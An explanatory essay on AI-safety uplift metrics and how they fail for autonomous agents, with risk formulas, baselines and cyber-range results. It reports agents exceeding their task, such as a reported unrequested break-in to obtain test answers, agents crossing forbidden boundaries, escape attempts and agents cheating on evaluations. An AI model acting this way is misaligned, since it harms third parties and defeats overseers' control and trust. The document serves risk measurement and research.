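# Does "uplift" still apply when AI agents cause harm without a human attacker?

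## What does uplift measure, and whom does it assume?

In AI safety, uplift is how much access to an AI system increases an actor's ability to cause harm. The term is used mostly for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, where the fear is that an AI model could give a novice skills that used to take years of training. Researchers usually measure uplift by giving one group of people an AI system and a comparable group only ordinary resources, such as a search engine, then comparing how well the groups do on the same task. The situation without the AI system is the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an uplift study as an assessment of how humans perform with a model compared with, for example, internet access alone.

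In practice, people use the word more loosely, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some of the variants. The research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI. The British government's AI safety institute uses it for the help AI gives bad actors in carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which doesn't involve a human at all.

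Uplift is even harder to apply to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human direction. Companies began to deploy agents in large numbers in 2025. An agent can carry out a whole attack on someone's behalf or do damage that nobody requested. Uplift compares people who have help with people who don't, and that comparison may not cover either case.

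### From dangerous answers to added ability

Much safety testing consists of red-teaming, in which testers try to coax harmful content out of a model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that these exercises stop once the content appears, without checking whether a user could do anything with it or whether a motivated person with a search engine could have got as far. They want evaluators to ask how much a model adds to the harm its users can do, rather than whether it ever produces dangerous content.

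How dangerous a model's output looks can differ from how much it adds to what a person can already do. A model that recites a textbook passage on a toxin produces dangerous content but adds almost nothing for anyone with access to a library. Helping a beginner work out why an experiment keeps failing could matter much more, even if the model never produces an alarming sentence.

The preference for uplift rests on the idea of marginal risk, which is expected harm with the AI system minus expected harm at the baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applied this idea to models that anyone can download, and found the marginal risk low for one kind of misuse and considerable for another. AI developers have since written the idea into their safety policies, which rely on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer or law requires stronger safeguards.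 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it by providing "material uplift", beyond publicly available research or tools, that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. The review marks the developer down for never specifying how much uplift is material.

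Experiments support the distinction between the quality of a model's output and the ability it adds to its user. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that together model the making of a virus. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the leading models of mid-2025, which already outscored experts on written biology tests. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) finished the core sequence. So few finished that the trial cannot rule out a real effect in either direction, and an analysis pooling all the tasks suggested a modest benefit of about 1.4 times. Still, nobody could have predicted these results from the models' test scores.

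In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in written attack plans. Non-experts drafted plans with and without a model, and specialists graded them without knowing which group had written them. In all four weapon domains, some plans written with the model earned ratings equal to an expert's instruction, but the researchers could confirm material uplift over public tools only in the radiological domain.

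### Three conditions and two ratios

Vaccaro and colleagues also propose a standard way to run and score such studies. At a minimum, they want the same tasks attempted under three conditions:

- people alone, with search engines, documentation and the other resources they would normally have (score H);
- the AI system alone (score AI);
- people with the AI system, using it as they would in real life (score HAI).

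The uplift ratio compares people with AI to people without it:

U = HAI / H

A value of 1 means that the AI system made no difference, and a value of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. Because the units cancel, U allows comparison between a study that counts correct answers and one that grades plans. A synergy ratio asks something else, namely whether the combination beats the better of its two parts:

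S = HAI / max(H, AI)

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports results that show how far U and S can diverge. In one test on human pathogens, each question asked for every true statement in a set. Biology novices scored 0.104 with only the internet and 0.413 with AI models, while the models alone averaged 0.411. So U = 0.413 / 0.104, or about 4.0, while S = 0.413 / 0.411, or about 1.0. On LAB-Bench, another biology test, novices with models scored 0.422 and the best model alone scored 0.605, so S was about 0.7. Zhang and colleagues think the novices were not getting the best out of the models. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, novices with models scored higher than the best model alone, 0.278 to 0.211. The written tests relied on only ten people without a science background, though the pattern recurs across several of the tests.

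U can be large simply because the starting score was low. On a virology test in the same study, the scores were 0.051 without models and 0.277 with them, so U is about 5.4. That is higher than on the pathogen test, even though the gain was smaller (23 points against 31). Some headline figures also look like U but are different measures. The "4.16×" that Zhang and colleagues report across all their tests is an odds ratio. The accuracies behind it, about 5% and a little over 17%, give a U of roughly 3.5. For comparison, Vaccaro and colleagues tabulated nine public evaluations of models on harmful tasks, and U ranged from 0.94 to 2.5 in the five that allowed a ratio. The lowest came from a RAND exercise in which teams planned biological attacks, and the highest came from Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4 on plans to acquire a bioweapon.

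When H is zero, dividing by it makes U infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues keep this case and call it a "novel-capability flag". It means that somebody who could not do the task at all now can, which in their view calls for the highest level of scrutiny. The reasoning is sound, but a zero in a small study is weak evidence that the true success rate is zero. If 6.6% of unaided people can finish a task, as in the laboratory trial, a control group of ten will contain no successes about half the time. A single success with AI would then trigger the flag, even though some people could do the task without AI.

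Vaccaro and colleagues include the AI-alone condition as a control. Without it, an experimenter could not tell whether a person worked well with the model or copied its answer. The AI-alone score is used to calculate S but not U. Their framework therefore already includes a measure of what a system does by itself, which they do not call uplift.

### What turns a model into an agent

An AI-alone score can describe a model or an agent, depending on how the test is set up. For most of their tests, Zhang and colleagues put each question to the model directly, with no worked examples, and recorded its answer, which tests a model rather than an agent. An agent also needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to plan and retry. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) explain that the scaffold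 gathers material such as emails, files and web pages and converts it into input the model can process. The scaffold then reads commands out of the text the model produces, executes them, for instance by running code or clicking a button, and feeds the results back to the model for the next round. The same model can thus be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another, and a better scaffold can raise its score with no change to the model.

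Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also separate capability from propensity. A system is capable of something if it would usually succeed when it tried. Its propensity is how often it takes a given kind of action when it could. A model may be able to teach someone to make a bioweapon but consistently refuse to. Uplift studies measure what a person and a model are capable of together. They can mostly leave propensity aside, apart from the model's readiness to refuse, because the person decides to attack. When an agent selects its own actions without such a person, the chance of harm depends on what the agent tends to do as well as what it can do. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, makes the related point that a model can be either dangerous or misaligned (departing from what its developers and users intended) without being both.

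### Assisted, delegated and agent-initiated

Two things vary between the cases that people discuss under the heading of uplift: who wanted the harm, and who did the work.

In an assisted attack, a person carries out the attack with an AI system's help. For example, someone trying to make a poison asks a chatbot why a reaction keeps failing, then tries again. The novices in the studies above all stood in for this person.

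In a delegated attack, a person supplies a harmful goal and an AI agent does the work. For example, a criminal might tell an agent to break into a company's network and copy its customer records, then check its progress an hour later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) cites a similar real case, reported by Anthropic, in which someone misused the company's model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025.

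Agent-initiated harm is harm from actions that an AI agent chose and no person asked for. The agent usually has instructions, but they are harmless. For example, an agent told to do well on a test might break into another company's computers to get the answers, as OpenAI's models did to the AI company Hugging Face in an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026.

Assisted and delegated attacks are hard to separate, since a person can steer an agent closely or hardly at all. Agent-initiated harm is easier to distinguish from both, because the test is whether anybody wanted the harmful act.

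### What the ratio takes for granted

U suits the assisted attack, and it carries that case's assumptions with it.

Measuring uplift requires a person who wants to cause harm. Experimenters cannot recruit real attackers, so they assign participants a motive. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a persona with a life history, a path to radicalisation and reasons for attacking. Intent is therefore a fixed input, the same with or without the model.

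Uplift also assumes that this person would try without AI. H is the score of people who made the attempt. The internet-only group in the laboratory trial, for example, had 39 sessions of four hours each. Outside the laboratory, many people with a grudge never start. If an AI system made an attack look easy enough that more of them tried, expected harm would rise, but U would not include the increase.

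To score success, the evaluator also has to specify the harm in advance. Hong and colleagues used criteria such as keeping a cell culture alive through three successive transfers. Gupta and colleagues had specialists rate each step of a plan for accuracy and completeness and estimate how likely it was to work.

A delegated attack still meets some of these assumptions. Somebody wants the harm, and their instruction to the agent also defines success. But that person may contribute little more than a sentence of text, and might never have attempted the attack alone. Agent-initiated harm involves no such person, so the denominator, H, is undefined rather than zero, which would mean that a person had tried unaided and failed.

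Researchers disagree about the right baseline even when there is a human attacker. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, compared novices using its new model with novices using a rival model, Kimi K3. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) acknowledges that there is no baseline in the usual sense for scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system.

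## What becomes of the calculation when there is no attacker?

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* mentions the missing baseline only in passing, because nearly all of it concerns attacks by people. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published it in December 2025 alongside *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The two papers explain step by step how to calculate expected harm from uplift, so readers can see which steps need an attacker.

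### How misuse models calculate harm

For each kind of attack, Murray and colleagues estimate four factors:

- the number of actors who carry out such attacks
- the number of attempts each actor makes in a year
- the chance that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from each success

Multiplying them gives the expected harm per year:

harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

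The chance of success usually depends on several other probabilities. An attacker who has to get into a network and then install malicious software needs both steps to work, so the modellers multiply the two probabilities. Sometimes either of two routes is enough, such as tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw. If one works 30% of the time and the other 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%.

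The researchers first estimate a baseline value of every factor for attackers who use little or no AI, relying on past incidents, threat data and expert review. They then estimate how AI would change each factor. Direct evidence is scarce, so they start from two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that AI models attempt by themselves. Cybench contains hacking exercises, and BountyBench uses flaws in real software. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and choose about five. For each, they ask experts to suppose that it is the hardest task a model can reliably do, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop the malware in this scenario. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and revise them. The researchers interpolate between the answers so that they can convert any model's benchmark score into a value for each factor. A simulation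 then combines the factors into a range for annual damage.

Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI systems of the time raised total risk above the baseline in seven of the nine attack scenarios. No single factor accounted for the increase. The estimates are uncertain, though, because nine human experts covered only one scenario, and language models playing the part of security experts supplied estimates for the rest. The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

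In these papers, uplift is thus an expert judgement about people, inferred from the score of a model working alone. It is also broader than the uplift ratio U because, besides how well attackers perform, it covers how many there are, how often they attack and how rich their victims are.

### Taking the attacker out

In a delegated attack, all four factors remain. Somebody still decides to attack, and cheap agents may let that person attack far more often.

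When an AI agent causes harm without a human attacker, the number of actors and the attempts per actor drop out of the calculation, because both count people's decisions to attack. Some definitions also exclude such harm. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) limits marginal risk in cybersecurity to threats that AI introduces or amplifies "through intentional misuse". By that definition, an agent that broke into a company without being told to would add nothing to marginal risk, regardless of the damage it did.

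SaferAI's definition is less strict. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests that the method should extend to loss of control, partly because those scenarios also involve an actor. But its scenario selection favoured familiar cases and left out those in which an AI agent is itself the attacker, on the grounds that novel scenarios would probably make up a small share of the risk over the next 12 months. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in within that period. The omitted category is therefore no longer hypothetical, although one incident doesn't refute a claim about shares of total damage.

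Without an attacker, the number of attempts depends on three other things: how many times people run the agent, how often a run offers an opportunity for harm, and the agent's propensity, or how often it takes such an opportunity. The last two factors of the misuse model carry over:

harm = runs × opportunity × propensity × chance of success × damage per success

A hacking benchmark can still help to estimate the chance of success, but not the propensity.

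The calculation needs a separate term for opportunity because propensity means little without it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested agents under every combination of three conditions: high or low pressure to reach a goal, intact or weakened constraints, and the presence or absence of a harmful action the agent could take. Agents crossed a forbidden boundary 32.2% of the time when such an action was available. They never did when it wasn't, which is true almost by definition. The paper reports this as a difference of 32.2 percentage points; a ratio would have required dividing by zero. It also found that weakened constraints and an opportunity together led to far more violations than either did alone. Multiplying an average opportunity by an average propensity would therefore underestimate the harm if opportunities tend to come up where constraints are weak.

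Evaluators can also confuse an agent's propensity to misbehave with the security of its environment. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) separates the agent's propensity to attempt something out of bounds from the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. If a test counts only completed escapes, a low score could mean that the agent rarely tries to escape or that the test environment blocks its attempts.

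The same paper treats the risk as building up over an agent's successive attempts until the agent escapes or stops. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step and never stops early. The chance of harm is about 1% over 100 steps and about 9.5% over 1,000. A rate measured in short tests would therefore badly understate the risk of long jobs.

### A worked example

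All the figures in this example are invented. The first two columns describe attacks by people, without and then with AI. The third describes agents that nobody asked to do harm.

| | Attackers without AI | Attackers with AI | Agents with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of attempts | 100 actors, 2 attempts each per year | 100 actors, 2 attempts each per year | 1,000,000 runs per year, 1 in 100,000 leading to a harmful attempt |
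| Attempts per year | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 3% | 20% |
| Successes per year | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Damage per success | $5m | $5m | $5m |
| **Expected harm per year** | **$10m** | **$30m** | **$10m** |
| Baseline | | $10m | $0 |
| Ratio to baseline | | 3 | undefined |
| Difference from baseline | | $20m | $10m |

The rate of 1 in 100,000 is the product of opportunity and propensity. For example, 1 run in 100 might give the agent an opportunity to cause harm, and the agent might take 1 in 1,000 of those opportunities.

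With human attackers, the ratio and the difference both work. AI triples the expected harm and adds $20m a year. The ratio of harms equals U here only because the chance of success is all that has changed. If AI also doubled the number of attackers, expected harm would reach $60m, six times the baseline, while U would stay at 3. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that its models don't yet link the chance of success to the number of attackers.

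The agents in the third column cause $10m of damage a year without anyone intending harm. Without them, that damage would be zero, so expected harm has a baseline value, unlike H, which stays undefined. Marginal risk can therefore still be calculated without an attacker, as $10m minus zero, but the ratio can't, because it would require dividing $10m by zero.

Ratios are also unstable when the baseline is close to zero. Suppose that older, cruder agents already caused $1,000 of such damage a year, making the ratio 10,000. If investigators later found that those agents had actually caused $10,000 a year, the ratio would fall to 1,000, while the difference would stay close to $10m.

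Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend stating increases in absolute terms even when a ratio can be calculated. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They favour using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than for those it creates, such as rogue AI. The choice makes no difference when the baseline is zero, because marginal risk then equals total risk.

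Other industries already set limits on total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable. Applying these limits doesn't require a comparison with a world without aircraft or reactors. The equivalent for agents would be a rate of harmful successes per run, which in the example is two per million.

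*CENTRY* (2026) likewise defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period, with no baseline. It adds that a model's risk may change with how it is deployed. In the example, doubling the number of runs would double the harm even though the model stayed the same.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. That advantage disappears when marginal and total risk are the same number, and rare behaviour is even harder to measure. Suppose testers ran the agent from the example 10,000 times and saw no harmful attempts. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 30 times the rate in the table. A million runs at that rate would lead to 300 attempts, 60 successes and $300m of damage. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with the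 same confidence, the testers would need about 300,000 runs under realistic conditions with no harmful attempts.

### Other things to compare with

A developer could still calculate a ratio by choosing a baseline other than a world without the system. Ziosi and colleagues found AI companies comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. Each comparison can produce a number for an agent, but the numbers measure different things.

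An agent can be compared with **a human doing the same task**. If the task is itself harmful, such as breaking into a network, comparing the agent with a skilled hacker shows how capable it is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly grades models for loss of control partly by comparing them with expert humans. But this comparison can't predict harm, because a hacker breaks in on purpose, whereas the agent might try once in 100,000 runs.

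The task could instead be the legitimate job that somebody gave the agent. The comparison then shows whether handing the job over increases or reduces risk. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for such decisions that compares an AI system with the process it would replace. Human employees also leak data and break things, so the baseline is no longer zero. If people doing the same million jobs would have caused one $5m incident a year, the marginal risk would be the agents' $10m minus that $5m, or $5m.

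However, people might not have done all of those jobs, because agents are cheap enough to use for work that nobody would have paid a person to do. The baseline for that extra work is again zero.

Comparing a model with its predecessor shows whether the latest release has made things worse. Testers can put both models through the same scenarios and calculate a usable ratio of their harm rates, as long as the older model sometimes did harm. European transport regulators apply a similar principle, known by its French initials, GAMAB, which says a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

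Risk can build up gradually when each model is compared with the one before it. If each release were 20% riskier than the last, every comparison might look tolerable, yet after ten releases the risk would be about six times as high. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues use the term "slippery slope" for developers justifying each release of a downloadable model by comparing it with the previous one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most companies' frameworks compare new models with existing AI, which can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

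Comparing models also leaves out how much people use them. A new agent that was half as likely as its predecessor to attempt harm, but ran ten times as often, would cause five times the damage.

**The same agent without some aid.** Testers can run an agent with and without an aid, such as a web browser or a second AI system to consult. Everything else stays the same, so the difference in results shows what the aid contributes. This is the closest match to an uplift study, with the agent in the person's place. Because the agent is present in both conditions, the result could help a company decide whether to give its agent a browser, but not whether to release the agent at all.

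**A world without the system.** Only this baseline shows how much harm would not have happened without the system. In the worked example the baseline is zero, which is why the ratio fails. "Without the system" could also mean either without this company's agent or without any agents, a problem Koessler and colleagues raise for AI risks in general. If the company withdrew its agent and every customer switched to an equally harmful rival, the withdrawal would prevent no harm. The agent's marginal risk would then be zero instead of $10m, even though it had done $10m of damage. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count their competitors' expected systems in this way, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

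### Baselines fixed at a date

Fixing a baseline at a date is one way to stop it from drifting. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does this with a criterion called "net new", one of five that a risk must meet before the company tracks it most closely. An outcome is net new if nobody could bring it about with existing tools and without frontier AI, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". OpenAI gives tools available as of 2021 as an example of existing tools, and it also measures help with biological and chemical weapons against them.

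Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a later date in one of its thresholds, which concerns AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The test is whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. According to a footnote, "otherwise" can mean in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

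*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* classes 2023-level technology as a "pre-AI" baseline and contrasts it with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently specify which one they mean.

A baseline fixed at a past date makes sense when the attacker is a person. Evaluators can ask what a novice could have done with the tools of 2021, and they can approximate the answer by giving today's participants a search engine but no AI model. Because the baseline doesn't change as models improve, evaluators can see the cumulative gain across successive releases.

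It is unclear how to apply the net-new test to agent-initiated harm, because the test refers to a "threat actor". Suppose an agent breaks into a company's network unasked. If evaluators look only at the outcome, it isn't new, since human hackers were breaking into networks long before 2021, and the test would exclude serious incidents. If they count the agent as the threat actor, the outcome is automatically new, since the agent didn't exist in 2021, and the test would include every incident, however trivial. Only scale and cost would still distinguish one case from another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar test of whether a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". That wording also assumes that someone is choosing between tools.

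Anthropic's 2023 baseline has the same limitation. It compares a weapons team using 2023 models with the same team using a newer model. A misaligned agent is itself the AI, so there is no earlier version of it without AI to compare it with. Anthropic sets the 2023 date only for the weapons threshold and gives no date for misaligned systems.

A fixed date still works as the baseline for subtraction. Agents did little damage on their own in 2021 or 2023, so it hardly matters which of those years a company picks, since either gives a baseline close to zero and a marginal risk close to the total. OpenAI's wording may change, as the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

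Companies also compare their models with those already on the market, sometimes within the same policy. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic may argue that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other systems unavoidably pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

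With a human attacker, it makes some sense to compare a model with its rivals, because someone who can already get help from one model gains little from a second that is just as good. Agents that cause harm by themselves don't substitute for one another in this way. Suppose a second company releases an agent identical to the one in the worked example, and customers run it another million times a year. Comparing the two models would show no difference and a ratio of exactly 1. But if the new runs were in addition to the old ones, expected harm would double from $10m to $20m. The second agent would add no expected harm only if each of its runs replaced one of the first agent's.

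## If an agent can finish a harmful task alone, what does that say about uplift?

In an end-to-end test, evaluators give an agent a whole task and record whether it finishes every stage without human help. This AI-alone score cannot yield an uplift ratio by itself, but it can set a lower bound on one. If an agent often succeeds alone, a person who can start it should succeed about as often. Evaluators can conclude much less when the agent fails, because it may have done most of the work before it got stuck.

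### How a cyber range works

Cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for rehearsing attacks, are the main example of such tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has built several. In its earlier ranges, experts arranged computers, services and security flaws into a chain of steps that starts after an attacker has got into the network.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. It has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The evaluators give the agent network access, tell it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

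AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It also reports that the model completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts. The three full runs completed 32 steps each, so the other seven must have averaged about 18.

The 30% completion rate is what somebody would get by starting the agent and leaving it alone. The step count gives partial credit and shows roughly how far the agent gets before a person would have to take over. Some steps are much harder than others, so the step count doesn't measure the percentage of the work completed. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on realistic networks, similarly argues for examining which parts of an attack agents can perform, as well as the final success rate.

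If each run had an independent 30% chance of succeeding, someone who ran the agent five times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. But failed attempts on a real network may alert its defenders, and AISI's range had no penalty for setting off alarms. The 30% rate is also uncertain, because three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

### Results from 2026

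AISI's scores rose quickly over the year:

| Range | Model | Runs completed in full |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
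| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy, the hardest range AISI has used so far, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted route to the goal. The agents had to gain administrative control of the research systems and prove it by recovering a particular secret. They received only that objective, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

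GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Mathur gives the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network.

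It is harder to judge how well the result carries over to other networks. An error in the range's setup gave the agents more access at the start than AISI intended, though they still had no login credentials. The machines had automated protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. But Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks larger budgets, better scaffolds or a human steering the agent could all improve the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models can do on a network like this one, but it doesn't extend to networks that a security team is monitoring.

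Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the tests as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he noted the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

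A perfect score on Zero Energy depends on the test as well as the models, since models still fall short of perfect scores on other end-to-end tests. One of these is CyScenarioBench, run by the AI security company Irregular, in which a model has to plan a full attack, adapt and recover from failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On a separate set of challenges involving real software and hardware, neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

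Evaluators also have to check that an agent didn't cheat to complete the task. AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that reaches the goal through a flaw in the test shows some ability, but its score overstates how often it could carry out the intended attack.

### A lower bound on uplift

Suppose that people complete a task 5% of the time without AI (H = 5%), and that an agent completes it 40% of the time alone (AI = 40%). A person who has the agent can always start it and leave it to work. That option succeeds 40% of the time. As long as people with the agent do no worse than this, their success rate HAI is at least 40%, and

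U = HAI / H ≥ AI / H = 40% / 5% = 8

Uplift is therefore at least 8, even though no one has run a trial of people using the agent. The true figure could be higher, because some people will help the agent past obstacles that would have stopped it.

The two scores have to describe the same task, with the same starting point, the same test of success and the same number of attempts. The last of these is easy to overlook. If both sides get ten independent attempts, people alone succeed at least once 40% of the time and the agent 99% of the time. The lower bound then falls from 8 to about 2.5, although neither the people nor the agent have changed. (Attempts by the same person are unlikely to be independent, however. If the 5% consists of a few skilled people who always succeed, ten attempts will not help the others.)

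People must also be able to start the agent. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, whereas a member of the public would face refusals and monitoring. Suppose only one would-be attacker in ten can get the agent to cooperate, and the other nine work without it. The overall success rate is then at least 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5%, or 8.5%, and the lower bound on U is 1.7 instead of 8. Safeguards would matter less for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. Haigh expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

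A range covers only part of an attack. The Last Ones, for example, starts after somebody has gained access to the network. If a person has to do that first stage unaided, with a 20% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 1% of the time without the agent and 8% with it. U is still 8 because the 20% appears in both the numerator and the denominator, but the absolute gain shrinks from 35 percentage points to 7. Detection doesn't cancel out in this way, because an agent that sets off more alarms than a careful human would lose some of its advantage on a monitored network. A range without defenders cannot measure that loss.

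The lower bound on uplift also depends on whose H is used. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, but with an agent that always succeeds, the lower bound is 1 / H. For novices who would complete Zero Energy 1% of the time, U would be at least 100. For a professional team that would complete it 80% of the time, U could not exceed 1.25, because nobody can succeed more than 100% of the time. A team that always succeeds without the agent would have a U of exactly 1, even if the agent cut its costs by 90%. The AISI result is therefore compatible with very large uplift for some people and none for others, at least when uplift counts only success.

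### When people make the agent worse

The lower bound holds only if people don't make the agent perform worse, and sometimes they do. They may override a correct answer, misread the agent's findings or stop it too early.

The synergy ratio S, which compares people using AI with the better of the two working alone, puts a number on this. When the agent is better than unaided people, S is HAI / AI, so

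U = S × AI / H

The lower bound holds whenever S is at least 1, as it was in Zhang and colleagues' tests on human pathogens and Humanity's Last Exam. On LAB-Bench, S was about 0.7, so inferring the novices' uplift from the best model's score would have overstated it by 43%.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found the same pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they tended to do better than the people alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The lower bound matters in that second case. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, and the combinations did better at creating content.

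Neither kind of task is much like leaving an agent to work for 15 hours. In a typical decision experiment, the person sees the AI's advice on each case and chooses whether to follow it, so they have many chances to interfere. Someone who delegates a whole attack has few chances to interfere, so the lower bound should be most reliable when the person does the least.

If people reduced the agent's success rate by 30%, as the LAB-Bench scores would suggest, U in the example would fall only from 8 to 5.6. They would have to make seven of every eight otherwise successful runs fail to remove the uplift altogether.

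Whether to make this correction depends on how the number will be used. A forecast of how ordinary users will do should include their mistakes. For a safety threshold, it seems wiser to assume that attackers will learn to let the agent work without interfering, since that takes no skill and they can share the advice with one another.

### Why a low score proves little

An agent that completes nine stages out of ten and always fails the last has an end-to-end score of zero. It could still be a great help to someone who can do the last stage. These figures are invented:

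| | First nine stages | Last stage | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Agent alone | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Person with agent | 80% | 50% | 40% |

Here U = 40% / 2.5% = 16, while the lower bound from the agent's own score is 0 / 2.5% = 0, which is correct but useless. The example assumes that the person can continue from where the agent stopped, which might be hard if the agent leaves its work disorganized.

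The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment. A person who could have got it past that point might have benefited a great deal or not at all, and the score doesn't show which. The same caution applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, which never reached the goal on Zero Energy but averaged 27% on Irregular's attack scenarios.

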